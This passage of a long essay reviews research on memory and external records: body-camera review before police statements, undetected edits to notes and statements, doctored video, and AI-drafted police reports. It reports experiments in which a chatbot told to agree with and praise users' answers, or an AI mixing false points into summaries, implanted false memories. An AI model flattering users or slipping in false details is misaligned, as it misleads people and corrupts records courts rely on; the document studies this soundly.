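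Delay is the most likely reason that watching first made so little difference in the Dutch experiment, while watching made such a large difference to the students. The Dutch officers wrote while the arrest was fresh, whereas the students had had a week to forget the theft. An officer who gives a statement days after a shooting would probably gain more from the video, but would also remember less to check it against.

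So the accuracy argument is a good reason to let officers watch their video at some point, but not to let them watch it before giving an account.

### The true details that people delete

Body cameras miss a lot. The Department of Justice notes that an officer may switch the camera on too late, although many models can save up to two minutes of footage from before that moment. An officer's outstretched arms may block the lens when a weapon is drawn, and a camera on the chest doesn't turn when the officer's head does. In the virtual bar, the students' heads pointed an average of 38 degrees away from their chests. The larger the angle, the larger the share of their statements that described things their camera hadn't recorded.

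These off-camera details made up 8% of the correct details in the final statement among students who watched the documentary, compared with 4% among those who watched their own footage. Part of that difference arose because the footage added many on-camera details, which made off-camera details a smaller share of the total.

People's changes to their first statements are clearer evidence. On average, the 24 students who wrote a statement, watched their footage and then revised it added 10.5 correct details and only 0.5 wrong ones. They also deleted 2.3 correct details and 0.7 wrong ones, or about three correct details for every error. Those who watched the documentary deleted almost nothing. Adams and colleagues found that the deleted correct details were ones the camera had missed, and they call this *camera conformity*.

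The result is tentative because the number of true deletions varied so much that a few students may account for most of them, and the difference from the documentary group only just reached statistical significance. The virtual camera also covered 60 degrees, while the widest police cameras cover about 130, so an officer's camera might miss less. But the experiment took place in one room with the camera always on, so the camera would have had fewer chances to miss things than on a real patrol. Students also have less reason than police officers to fear what happens if their statement doesn't match the video.

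The experiment also can't show whether the students' memories changed or whether they just went along with the other source, as some people did in the misinformation experiments.

Adams and colleagues had expected that writing a statement first would protect such details, but it didn't. The students, however, were editing their only copy. If a police force keeps the first account and requires officers to mark their changes, investigators can see what was deleted and ask about it. The experiment is therefore a strong argument for keeping both versions, and it suggests that a two-step policy would lose much of its value if the revised report replaced the original.

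Under a watch-first policy, there would be no account from before the officer saw the video. Vredeveldt and Kesteloo describe how an officer could leave something out without deciding to. Suppose a robbery involves two getaway cars and the camera captured only one. Going over the recorded car strengthens the officer's memory of it and can make the other car harder to recall, an effect psychologists call *retrieval-induced forgetting*. The officer might then describe the recorded car in detail and forget to mention the other. Earlier research established the effect in other settings, but the evidence that it happens with body-camera video is still indirect.

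### Can officers still report what they were thinking?

An investigator can use the video to check an officer's report of what happened, but not of what the officer believed or feared. Researchers therefore have to compare what the officer says before and after watching.

Pezdek, Shapland and Barragan (2022) tested this with 61 officers in a police shooting simulator. Each officer went through two scenarios and answered questions about both straight afterwards. They later answered the questions again after watching the video of only one scenario, so each officer served as their own comparison. According to the Department of Justice's account of the study, watching the video generally made answers about the event more accurate. It also led officers to change more of their answers, adding new information and omitting things they had first reported. Their reports of their own state of mind also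 changed. In a second experiment, watching the video several times didn't improve accuracy.

The Department of Justice calls these results "definitive", while noting that they come from only one study. That word seems too strong, since some officers may have changed their answers only because they trusted the video more than their memory. But a court that wants to know what the officer perceived needs the first answer whether or not the video changed the officer's memory, so the finding supports recording that answer before the officer watches the video.

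An earlier conference poster, *Cognitive Consequences of Viewing Body-Worn Camera Video Footage* (Hengerer, 2018), used a first-person shooter video game to simulate a police incident. Watching a recording of their own play influenced people's memory of their state of mind but not their memory of the event, which suggests that memory for one's own thoughts may be especially easy to influence. The participants were gamers rather than police officers, and in the 2022 study both kinds of answer changed. Still, both studies found an effect on state of mind, which the camera can't record.

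People also cannot recover the officer's perspective just by watching the video. In two preregistered experiments, Pezdek and her coauthors compared officers who had taken part in a simulated incident with civilians who later watched the body-camera video online. The two groups gave different answers to many questions about what had happened and about state of mind. If the officer's first account is lost or was never taken, a jury that watches the video carefully may still get the officer's perceptions wrong.

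### The people who judge the footage

This section has so far treated the video as the standard for checking the officer's account. But investigators, jurors and the public also have to interpret the video, and what they have read or already believe affects how they interpret it.

Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017), in *Believing is Seeing*, tested this with six minutes of real footage from Athens-Clarke County, Georgia. An officer tries to remove a drunk young man from a hotel, loses patience and beats him to the ground with a baton. The officer's written report said the man had struck him first, which the footage doesn't show. The researchers added a false claim that the man had a knife in his pocket. All 43 people in a separate check said the footage showed no knife.

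In the first experiment, 408 people read the report, watched the video, or did both. They then answered six multiple-choice questions, such as why the officer might have been afraid. Some of the answer choices fitted the report but not the video. On average, people who had seen only the video chose about 0.3 of those answers, people who had read only the report chose about 3.5, and people who had done both chose about 2. Whether they saw the report or the video first made no significant difference. A second experiment with 947 people produced similar averages.

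Watching the video reduced the influence of the false report but didn't remove it. People may have falsely remembered seeing a knife, or they may have reasonably inferred that the officer had noticed one the camera missed, and the questions don't distinguish between the two. That inference was wrong here, and it had consequences, because people who had read the report and watched the video tended to see the officer more favourably than those who had only watched. People who identified strongly with the police also judged the officer more favourably.

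Adams and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged an officer's actions as less intentional when they watched body-camera footage than when they watched dashboard-camera footage of the same incident. A body camera doesn't show the officer wearing it, so viewers may think less about what the officer chose to do.

These results suggest that people do not always defer to machine records. When nobody pointed out that the human account conflicted with the video, viewers blended the two, even where the video didn't support the account. A written account taken before the officer watches the video is valuable evidence of what the officer perceived, but it can also mislead the people who are supposed to check it.

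### Do honest mistakes look like lies?

The strongest argument for letting officers watch the video first is that honest mistakes could damage their credibility. In *MCCA Policy Recommendation*, Smith makes this case on behalf of the Major Cities Chiefs Association, which represents police chiefs in large cities. He argues that stress distorts perception, and in a 2009 study of more than 100 officers involved in shootings, 94% reported altered perceptions before or during the firing. Officers who give an account from memory will therefore make honest mistakes, he says, which defence lawyers and campaigners will present as lies, and once a statement is on record "it cannot be unsaid." American courts have long let witnesses refresh their memories from notes before they testify, and Smith sees the video as a similar aid.

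He thinks the two-step policy makes the problem worse. Investigators will take notes of the first interview and may record it, and lawyers may be able to obtain those records. The file will then contain two inconsistent statements from the same officer.

*Body-Worn Camera Versus Officer Reports* (Anderson, Jones and Strange, 2025) describes two experiments, with 1,580 people in total, that tested whether the public reacts as the chiefs fear. In the first, 1,372 people read a report by an officer who had shot a man in the leg and said that the man had a knife. They saw no footage, but were told either that the video showed the knife or that it didn't. The experiment also varied whether the officer had written the report before or after watching the video.

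The chiefs were right about the damage. On a scale from 1 to 7, the published averages imply that trust in the officer's report fell from about 5.8 to 3.6 when it conflicted with the video, while trust in the video itself fell only from about 6.2 to 5.8. The share of people who would find the officer guilty rose from 18% to 46%.

In the second experiment, 208 people watched the Athens-Clarke County footage and read a version of the officer's report that mentioned a knife. As in the first experiment, people who heard that the report and video were inconsistent trusted the report less, but hearing this had no significant effect on whether they wanted to charge or convict the officer. People may have been readier to excuse a mistake after seeing how unclear the footage was. But this officer used a baton instead of a gun, and the sample was much smaller, so comparing the two experiments doesn't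 establish that seeing the footage protects officers from harsher punishment.

When asked to rank four explanations, about half the people in each experiment put "the officer thought he saw a knife" first, and about a fifth put lying first. So an officer can lose a good deal of trust even among people who think the mistake was honest. The discrepancy in these tests was about the fact that justified the force. Misremembering the colour of a jacket might reduce trust much less.

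People thought it much more reasonable for officers to watch the video after writing their account than before (6.1 against 4.2 out of 7 in the first experiment), which counts against watch-first. Yet the order had no detectable effect on how much they trusted the officer or wanted to punish him. An officer who contradicted the video without having seen it got no more sympathy than one who contradicted it after watching. Supporters of the two-step policy often say investigators should expect discrepancies, but the public doesn't seem to allow for them unprompted. Anderson and colleagues suggest explaining the limits of memory and cameras to jurors and the public, though they didn't test whether this would help.

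Watching the video first has risks for honest officers too. In *The Case for Delaying Video Review in Officer Involved Critical Incident Investigations*, Lewis (2026), a retired homicide detective, argues that officers should be interviewed first and then see the video straight afterwards if they choose. He warns that an officer who has watched the video may mention something visible in it that they hadn't noticed at the time. A reviewer could then ask why the officer fired despite knowing this.

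Even if watch-first protects officers' credibility, it does so by making agreement between the report and the video much less informative. In *Principles for Developing a Body-Worn Camera Policy for Police Officers*, a presentation for the San Francisco police, Pezdek (2023) compares watch-first to telling a fingerprint expert that the suspect's DNA was at the scene before asking whether the fingerprint matches. The expert's "yes" no longer counts as separate evidence. Pezdek also says that a report that matches the video should arouse suspicion. That may be true of a long and chaotic incident, but an officer could easily get every detail of a short, simple one right from memory.

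Discrepancies can also expose reports that are wrong. Leiden Psychology Blog's *Discrepancy between images and official police reports* describes a Dutch case in which a court acquitted a defendant based on video footage, and notes several published rulings in which police reports and footage disagreed. Deferring to the video may well be right in such cases. But a force that lets officers fit their reports to the video will find fewer of these discrepancies, including those it should worry about.

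### What police forces do

Opinion has moved towards the two-step policy over the past decade, though police chiefs remain divided. In 2014, the Police Executive Research Forum, a policing research organisation, recommended letting officers watch first. In 2023 it reversed that advice for critical incidents, recommending that officers be interviewed about their perceptions, then watch the video and make any clarifications. The Major Cities Chiefs Association endorsed watching first the following year. The Department of Justice describes the two-step policy as a compromise that is gaining support. It concludes from the research that watching can alter an officer's memory of an event, but calls for more studies.

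Legal scholars and civil-rights advocates have mostly favoured taking an officer's account before the officer watches the video. Farber (2024) argues for this order on grounds of accuracy and accountability. Upturn's *The Illusion of Accuracy* recommends a two-step process it calls "clean reporting", and argues that unrestricted viewing undermines the value of police reports as independent evidence.

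Pezdek advises interviewing officers thoroughly within 24 hours, using questions that don't suggest answers, and keeping both versions of the report with the later edits clearly marked. Vredeveldt and Kesteloo would also have officers say what prompted each change and cite the timestamp in the video. A reader could then separate what the officer remembered from what the officer learned by watching.

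Practice has shifted more slowly than expert opinion. When the Police Executive Research Forum surveyed 156 agencies in 2023, 56% let officers watch their video before making a statement about a critical incident, compared with about 92% in an earlier review. The two samples contained different agencies, so the real fall may be larger or smaller. Among the big-city forces that answered the chiefs' association's survey, 60% let officers watch first. The written policy of the New York Police Department, the country's largest force, explicitly permitted this when the Department of Justice reviewed it.

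State laws conflict as well. Florida requires forces with body cameras to let officers watch before writing a report or giving a statement, and Connecticut gives officers a right to view the recording when they make a formal statement about force. Illinois allowed watching first in its 2015 law but changed the rule in 2021 and now bars officers from watching before they write reports on shootings, other deadly force and force that causes great bodily harm. The ban also covers reports an officer must write in response to a misconduct complaint. New Jersey generally lets officers watch first but makes exceptions for critical incidents.

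Almost all of this argument concerns the most serious cases. For routine reports, between 89% and 99% of the federally funded agencies in the Department of Justice's review let officers consult their video, depending on the year. That share barely changed between 2015 and 2020. Someone on trial after an ordinary arrest may therefore face a police report that matches the video, with no way to tell how much of the report came from the officer's memory.

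## Do people notice when a record has been changed?

The police officers in those experiments watched unedited footage, though a body camera might still miss a second car. When somebody changes a record, the person who was there may be the only one able to notice. Experiments suggest that people often miss such changes, though the results vary a lot with the kind of record and the size of the change.

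### Otto's notebook

Philosophers argued about trust in outside records before psychologists tested it. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook. To get to the Museum of Modern Art in New York, Otto looks up the address in his notebook, while a woman called Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so the address is one of his beliefs even before he looks it up. The notebook qualifies because of how Otto uses it. He always carries it, finds things in it easily, and wrote the entries because he accepted them at the time. He also trusts what he reads automatically, much as Inga trusts what comes to mind.

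In 2004, the philosopher Kim Sterelny objected to that automatic trust. Other people can get at a notebook, and some may want to deceive its owner, so a careful user should check its entries for tampering. But the more Otto does this, the more his notebook resembles advice from a stranger rather than Inga's memory.

Other people can alter Inga's memory too, as the misinformation effect shows. But they have to ask her a leading question or tell her something false, which gives her some chance to object. Someone could rewrite Otto's notebook while he slept. Sterelny's advice is also of little use to Otto, because he keeps a notebook so that he doesn't have to remember. It is more useful to people like the furniture buyer, who still have a memory to check the record against.

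Otto's trust was reasonable partly because he wrote the entries himself, but people often don't write the entries in AI-held records. Feng and Liu (2025), in *Redefining External Memory in the AI Era*, argue that personalised AI tools increasingly build a person's external memory from data the person never set out to record. Someone who reads such an entry may be seeing it for the first time, in which case they can't ask themselves whether it is what they wrote.

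The reader of an entry has to decide whether to accept it, whoever wrote it. Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, call this the *endorsement problem*, a term they borrow from Arango-Muñoz. They had reasons to expect that people would handle it badly. People study less when they expect to have a file, and they may know this about themselves, so they can attribute an unfamiliar entry to their own forgetting. Computer files have also nearly always been right in the past.

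### A word that nobody said

Risko and colleagues tested this on 72 students at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Each student heard a list of about 20 unrelated words, one every four seconds, and typed them into a text file. The experimenter then switched off the student's screen, and the student counted backwards by sevens for 30 seconds. When the screen came back on, the student wrote the words on paper and could consult the file while doing so. For each word, they rated from 0% to 100% how confident they were that it had been on the original list.

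For the first three rounds, nobody tampered with the file. In the fourth, while the student was counting, the experimenter secretly added an unrelated word to the list. The word was at the top for half of the students and in the middle for the other half.

All 72 students copied out the extra word. The researchers then asked them whether anything had stood out, first about the experiment in general and then about the last list. Even when asked about the last list, 86% of the students with the word in mid-list and 56% of those with it at the top showed no sign of having noticed. When the researchers said they might have added a word and asked which one, 28% of the mid-list group and 53% of the top-of-list group identified it. Guessing would have been right about 5% of the time, so roughly a quarter of the first group and half of the second could really tell.

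Everyone copied the word, but fewer were fooled by it. Of the 36 students with the word at the top, 17 wrote it down and then gave it 0% confidence, as did two of the 36 with the word in the middle. They may have thought their job was to copy the file, or reasoned that the word must have been on the list even though they couldn't remember it. Risko and colleagues therefore warn against treating the copying as proof that the students believed the file. The copying is still a bad sign for oversight, because anyone who saw only the copied list wouldn't know that some students doubted the word.

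Two further experiments, one with 40 students and one with 120, tested whether the word would stay in people's memories once the file was gone. After the fourth round and another half-minute of counting, the students took a surprise test without the file. They had to say whether each word in a series had been in the audio for the final list. The table gives the share of "yes" answers.

| Type of word | 40 students | 120 students |
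|---|---|---|
| Really on the final list | 66% | 70% |
| Inserted into the file | 60% | 48% |
| On the third list | 40% | 35% |
| On the first list | 16% | 18% |
| New | 2.5% | 4% |

In the smaller experiment, students accepted the inserted word almost as often as the real ones. The comparison with new words is less impressive than it looks, because by the time of the test the students had already met the inserted word in the previous round. They were right to find it familiar but wrong about where they had met it, which is a source-monitoring error. Words from the third list are a fairer comparison, because students had also met those in the wrong round. Students accepted the inserted word more often than those words in both experiments, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after Risko and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The students had also seen the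 inserted word more recently, which could explain the difference. So the experiments provide good evidence that people accept an altered file while they are using it, and weaker evidence that the alteration then becomes a false memory.

The larger experiment also had students judge one word at a time, instead of copying the list, while they had the file open. Most (78%) said that they had heard the inserted word, and most of those said "definitely". But "yes" had been the right answer for every earlier word, so some students may have been answering out of habit. Some who accepted the word may also have half-noticed it. When it was in mid-list, they took about 1.6 seconds to accept it, compared with 1.1 seconds for a real word in the same position. Students who rejected the word while they had the file were much less likely to accept it later without the file (26%, compared with 54% of those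 who had accepted it).

Risko and colleagues think that people would be worse at noticing changes in everyday life, because the students had less than a minute to forget the list, and people often open a file after weeks or months. That seems right for dull details. But nothing depended on the words in the list, and a random noun doesn't contradict anything, so the buyer would probably look harder at a new line that read "customer pays for storage". Someone who alters a record on purpose, though, can choose a line that fits.

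All three experiments added something to the record, whereas the buyer's summary left something out. Omissions are probably even harder to catch, but these experiments didn't test that.

### What a warning changes

People can get better at spotting changes once they know that someone has altered the record before. Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing the Perceived Reliability of an External Memory Store Reduces Susceptibility*, used the same method but added a fifth round. After the fourth round, the researchers revealed the word they had typed into the file and asked participants whether they had noticed it. In the fifth, the researchers secretly added a word again.

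In the first experiment, with 32 students, 94% accepted the inserted word before the warning and 72% accepted the next one after it. The second experiment, conducted online with 160 people, tested whether habit could explain these results. Participants typed out the words themselves and were told to leave out any they thought they hadn't seen. Most still typed the inserted word in the fourth round, which suggests that habit doesn't explain the earlier results. Half of the participants then got the warning, and the share of this group who typed the inserted word fell from 78% to 41%. Among those who got no warning, it fell from 65% to about 58%.

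After the warning, people still accepted real words about as often as before, so they had become better at telling the two kinds apart rather than more suspicious of everything. Pereira and colleagues couldn't tell whether participants had studied the last list harder or consulted their memories more at the test. Warned and unwarned participants reported relying on the file about equally, which is weak evidence against the second explanation, but people may not be good at judging how much they relied on it.

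A further experiment in Pereira's thesis, *Susceptibility to External Memory Store Manipulation*, found that telling people they will lose access to the file also helps. This fits Kelly and Risko's finding that people study harder when they know they won't have the list.

Two in five people still accepted the next insertion, even though these warnings were unusually good. They named the change, came straight after it and concerned the participant's own file. A standing notice that an AI system "can make mistakes" is much vaguer, and readers see it every day without anything going wrong. I expect it to help far less than a specific warning such as "last Tuesday's summary got the quantity wrong", but Pereira and colleagues didn't compare the two.

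### When witnesses read their own altered statements

A list of unrelated words is meaningless and easy to forget, but researchers have also altered people's accounts of events they had watched. This work grew out of studies of *choice blindness*, in which people choose something, receive something else and fail to notice the switch. In the original version, an experimenter showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and used a card trick to hand them the one they had not chosen. Many people then gave reasons for choosing the photograph they had been handed.

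In *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory*, Cochran (2015) applied the idea to witnesses. In an online experiment, 180 students watched a three-minute slideshow in which someone steals a woman's wallet. They then answered ten questions about it, such as how tall the thief was, on 15-point scales. About 15 minutes later, they saw their answers again, but the program had moved three of them by four points. A student who had put the thief at 5 feet 10 inches might read that they had said 6 feet. After another break, the students answered all ten questions again.

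Students changed 61% of the altered answers, compared with 41% of the unaltered ones. When they changed an altered answer, they moved it towards the false version 81.5% of the time, so about half of all the altered answers moved that way. Changes to the unaltered answers went equally often in each direction.

But the average shift was small, about one point out of the four, or half an inch for the thief's height. The false height was also only two inches from what the student had said, and many students must have been guessing, so they would be unlikely to remember their answers exactly. Seeing their unaltered answers again may also have helped students repeat them, which would exaggerate the contrast between altered and unaltered answers.

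Cochran couldn't say exactly how many people noticed, but it was probably between 4% and 36%. Only 4% wrote anything that showed they had worked out what was going on. The figure rises to 36% if it includes everyone who guessed the purpose of the study or found anything odd about it.

Half of the students had read that the altered answers came from another participant. These students changed their own answers at least as much as those who thought the altered answers were theirs, and by one measure more. So the effect doesn't seem to depend on special trust in one's own record. Cochran suggests that people may be more resistant when the answers are supposedly their own, because they might notice that they never gave them.

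Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, made much larger changes, face to face. They showed 54 volunteers a film of a kidnapping and asked them to mark on a line how far they agreed with statements such as "The older man wears glasses." While one experimenter chatted with the volunteer, another peeled off a sticker with the original marks and filled in new ones, in some cases turning "agree" into "disagree". The volunteers then had to explain their answers. Most failed to notice a switch, and most of those later changed their account to match it. When nobody had altered their answers, only a small minority changed their account on the same points.

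Line-ups have given more mixed results. Stille and colleagues describe a second experiment by Cochran and his coauthors, published in 2016. Witnesses picked a suspect from photographs and later saw a different photograph presented as their choice. Among those who didn't notice the change, 54% picked someone else when asked again, and 57% of these (about three in ten of all who hadn't noticed) picked the person the researchers had substituted.

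Sagana and colleagues found a much weaker effect. When people had briefly spoken to two supposed tourists and then picked them out from photographs, they missed 41% of the switches made to their choices. People who had watched filmed crimes missed at most 6%, and a day later none of them had moved towards the false choice. In a study of memory for past rule-breaking, people caught about 90% of the changes to their answers. But Cochran cites work on psychological symptoms in which 63% of people accepted both false answers that researchers attributed to them.

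These studies differ in too many ways to show why people notice some changes and miss others. "People don't notice" clearly seems too strong as a general rule. The safest conclusion is that when a witness reads and signs a statement, that doesn't show it matches what they originally said, especially on details they were never sure about.

### Doctored video

Video is more persuasive than a typed statement in one respect, since it appears to show the event itself. *Innocent But Proven Guilty* (Nash and Wade, 2008) tested whether a fake video could convince people that they had done something wrong a few hours earlier.

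Researchers filmed 30 students, one at a time, as they gambled with fake money on a computer quiz. A green tick meant the student should take money from the bank, and a red cross meant they should pay money back. Before each student returned for a second session, the researchers took a clip of a correct answer and replaced the tick on the screen with a cross, so that the student seemed to be taking money they owed. The experimenter accused every student of doing this and said there was video of it, but showed the clip to only half of them.

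All 30 signed a confession, although it meant losing their £6 payment. They might have signed only to get the matter over with, so the researchers also listened to what the students said in the waiting room to an accomplice posing as another participant. Judging by these conversations, 67% of those who had watched the clip fully believed that they had taken the money, as did 60% of those who had only heard about it. Nobody who had watched the clip rejected the accusation entirely, while a third of the others did.

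This was easy to believe, since the students had answered about ten of the 15 questions wrong and could have slipped up once. In a second experiment, the researchers accused another 30 students of doing it three times, which outsiders rated as quite implausible. This time 73% of those who saw the video fully believed the accusation, compared with 13% of those who had only heard about the video. So hearing about a video may be enough to convince people of a plausible accusation, but they seem to need the footage to believe an implausible one. With 15 people in each group, the exact percentages are very uncertain. The experiments also had no group that was accused without any mention of a video, so they don't show how many people would have believed the experimenter's word alone. Many of the students who had only heard about the video said they wouldn't have.

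In the waiting room, one student who had seen the video was asked whether they remembered the incident and replied, "No, but I've looked at the video, and it's kind of quite clear." Deferring to the video is understandable, since people do make careless slips and forget them, and most videos are genuine. Nash and Wade explain the students' reasoning with a model of how false beliefs form. Someone who can't remember an event rejects the claim that it happened if they think they would have remembered it. If they aren't sure they would have, they look for outside evidence, and in this case the only outside evidence was fake.

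The students could have suspected the video, since editing software was already common. When Nash and Wade asked 66 other people, 75% could name at least one editing program and half had edited photos or video themselves. Yet nobody in the first experiment guessed what the study was about. In the second, the researchers replaced four people who were suspicious, but even the two who had seen the video didn't suggest it was fake. Viewers may be warier now that they have heard so much about AI-generated video, though convincing fakes are also far easier to make.

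Wade, Green and Nash (2010), in *Can fabricated evidence induce false eyewitness testimony?*, turned the method on witnesses. Each participant did the gambling task beside a partner, and the experimenter later claimed that the partner had cheated. Participants could sign a statement against the partner, but only if they had seen the cheating themselves. According to Medical Xpress' *Fake video dramatically alters eyewitness accounts* (2009), nearly 40% of those who watched a doctored video signed at the first request, and another 10% signed at the second. Among those who had only heard that a video existed, 10% signed, as did about 5% of those who heard only the accusation. (The paper's own summary puts the difference at threefold, which is less dramatic.)

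Some people who signed may have thought that watching the video counted as seeing the cheating, or trusted the experimenter and wanted to help, so a signature doesn't show that a person has acquired a false memory. The reason hardly matters to the partner who faces punishment, because the file would contain the video and a statement from an eyewitness who agreed with it because they had watched it.

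### When an AI supplies the false detail

AI systems can now do what the experimenters in these studies did by hand, and researchers have begun to test the effect. In each of the following experiments, they set up an AI to mislead people and then tested what those people remembered. They did not point out a conflict between the AI's version and a participant's memory and ask which one the participant would trust. So the experiments show that misleading AI output can change what people report, but not that people knowingly prefer an AI's record to their own memory.

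For *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security-camera video of an armed robbery. Three of the four groups then answered 25 questions about it, five of them misleading. One was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. One group used an online form, and another used a chatbot that followed a script. The third talked to a chatbot run by a language model, which the researchers had told to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. If someone answered yes about the car, this chatbot confirmed it, added details and called their attention to detail "commendable". The fourth group got no misleading questions.

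Everyone then took a memory test and took it again a week later. The table shows how many of the five false details people accepted.

| What people did before the test | Straight afterwards | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 11% | 20% |
| Online form | 22% | 29% |
| Scripted chatbot | 27% | 28% |
| Chatbot that agreed and praised | 36% | 37% |

The 36% is a share of answers, not of people. The scripted chatbot wasn't significantly worse than the form, which suggests that talking to a machine did little harm by itself. The agreement and praise seem to have made the difference, much as police reassurance made Jennifer Thompson surer of her mistaken identification. Over the week, the gap narrowed from about 26 percentage points to 16 because the people who had been asked no misleading questions made more errors later.

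A chatbot that tends to go along with its users could do something like praising every answer in a police interview, even though no sensible police force would instruct it to. The experiment doesn't show how often that happens.

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI closer to the kind people use to go over a document or meeting. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. The researchers had 180 people read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Some then read an AI-written summary of the article, and others discussed it with a chatbot. In half of these cases the AI was honest, and in the other half it mixed false points in with the true ones. A fifth group had no summary or chatbot.

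People who talked to the misleading chatbot remembered the most false points and the fewest true ones. They were also less confident about the true points than people who dealt with an honest AI. This could make them more likely to defer to a machine record later, because someone less sure of a correct memory has less reason to stand by it.

The misleading summary had a weaker effect. According to the paper's abstract, it increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was small enough to be due to chance. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and decades of misinformation research suggest that false written details do some harm. A conversation may do more harm because the chatbot can repeat a false point and get the user to respond to it. If so, the buyer would run a greater risk by asking an assistant about the call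 than by reading the recap. But participants took the test immediately and had no personal stake in the articles, while the buyer has money at risk and other people to ask.

*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) tested whether seeing edited pictures affects people's memory of the originals. The 200 participants had two minutes to look through 24 images, including a wedding and several news scenes, and then played the video game Pac-Man for two minutes. One group then saw the same images again. A second group saw the set after an AI tool had edited 12 of the images, for example by changing a woman's expression or adding a military vehicle. Two more groups saw five-second AI-generated videos made from the original or the edited images. Everyone then answered questions about the originals.

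On the 12 images, people who had seen the originals twice gave wrong answers 19% of the time, compared with 31% for those who had seen edited images and 39% for those who had seen videos made from edited images. People who had seen videos made from the unedited images were wrong 24% of the time, which wasn't clearly different from 19%. So the false content seems to have mattered more than the movement.

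The researchers had told participants that the second set would be "filtered" versions, and every image carried a label saying that AI had enhanced it. People still mixed up the two sets. Since everyone saw the label, the experiment can't show whether it helped a little, but it clearly didn't prevent the confusion. Unlike the warning that Pereira and colleagues gave, the label didn't say what the AI had changed.

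The pictures were strangers', and people saw each one for about five seconds. Someone who had been at the wedding would have many more memories to check the picture against. The same group of researchers, based mainly at the MIT Media Lab and working with Loftus, ran all three AI experiments, so replications by other teams would be valuable.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues worry more about small edits to people's own photographs than about obvious fakes. Phone software can already combine the best parts of several shots or remove people from the background, sometimes at the moment of capture. They imagine someone taking a picture at what later turns out to be a crime scene. An automatic filter deletes a bystander and doesn't keep the original, so the photographer may have no idea that the bystander was ever in the picture.

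## What changes when an AI writes the record?

If a phone filter deletes a bystander from a photo, the photographer can still describe the scene. When software drafts the description too, the job of the person who was there becomes correcting an account they didn't write. Police reports show what difference this makes, because the officers who sign them are eyewitnesses and courts rely on the reports.

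The best-known AI tool for writing police reports is Draft One, which Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, announced in April 2024. Hundreds of US police departments now use it, according to *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026). Fradella and White point out that nearly all criminal convictions come from guilty pleas, so a police report is often the main account used to resolve a case.

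### From audio to signature

*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes how Draft One works. (Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, is not the Adams behind the virtual bar experiment.) The software first transcribes the officer's body camera audio. The officer enters some basic facts, such as the type of crime, its seriousness and whether there was an arrest. A language model then turns the transcript and these facts into a narrative with a standard structure, including the background, what the officer and the suspect did, and the grounds for suspicion.

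The draft is based only on speech, so it will miss a suspect's raised fist unless somebody mentioned it aloud. Axon experimented with software that describes the video but soon decided that the technology wasn't ready, according to Fortune (2024).

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, investigated the tool in 2025 using public records and Axon's manuals. It found that the drafts contain bracketed prompts where officers can add what they observed, but officers can also just delete the brackets. After editing, officers sign a statement that they have reviewed the report and made the edits needed to match their recollection. They can then paste the text into the department's records system.

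Some of the officer's own knowledge gets into the report through what they say during the incident. In the department that Adams and colleagues studied, the training encouraged officers to describe their actions and observations aloud and to record a spoken summary. This has an advantage over writing from memory hours later, because an officer who says "he's got something in his hand" leaves evidence of what they perceived at the time, before any draft could influence them. But officers have the least time to talk in fast and frightening incidents, where their perceptions matter most.

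The officer has to add whatever else they remember while filling in the brackets, editing and signing, when a finished narrative is already on the screen.

### Correcting instead of recalling

An officer who reviews an AI draft only has to notice whether anything looks wrong, whereas writing a report from scratch requires working out what happened and in what order. This difference matters most for details that the draft omits. A bracketed prompt in the draft can remind the officer to describe the suspect's clothes, but no prompt will appear for a second getaway car that nobody mentioned aloud.

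A draft can also include details the officer doesn't remember hearing, as happened to one officer described in Fortune. The software may well have been right, since a microphone can pick up a remark a busy officer misses. But the officer can't honestly say such a detail matches their recollection, and a reader of the signed report will assume the officer heard it.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argues that officers should record their memories before an AI's version can contaminate them. Much the same objection applies to watching the video before reporting, except that a draft can add its own errors. In a later article, the ACLU calls the contamination of memory "not even theoretically solvable". That seems too strong, because an officer could dictate an account before opening the draft, although this would use up much of the time the tool is supposed to save.

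There is some direct evidence that errors in AI-generated reports can contaminate memory. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report about it that contained errors. The errors distorted both what people remembered and how they perceived the incident, according to the team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report*. Two safeguards, including actively reviewing the report, gave partial protection. The participants had only read about the incident, so an officer who had been there would have more memory to set against the errors.

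The officer may also remember less later. In RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports*, Adams says officers will very likely recall less as they go from writing reports to reviewing them, and Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, makes a similar argument. This is a prediction about officers, not a measurement, but it fits the finding that people recalled less of essays they had written with a language model.

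A weaker memory would matter most in court. Officers who testify months or years later typically reread their reports to get the details right, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. If software wrote most of the report, the officer may be learning the software's account. Testimony that agrees with the report would then be poor evidence that either is correct.

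### Why the trial found no time saved

Axon promoted Draft One mainly on speed. Its publicity quoted an officer whose department had tested the tool and spent 82% less time on reports. Adams and colleagues tested this in Manchester, New Hampshire, by randomly assigning 42 patrol officers to use the tool and 43 to write as usual. The officers submitted 755 reports, and the researchers measured the time from opening each report to sending it for review.

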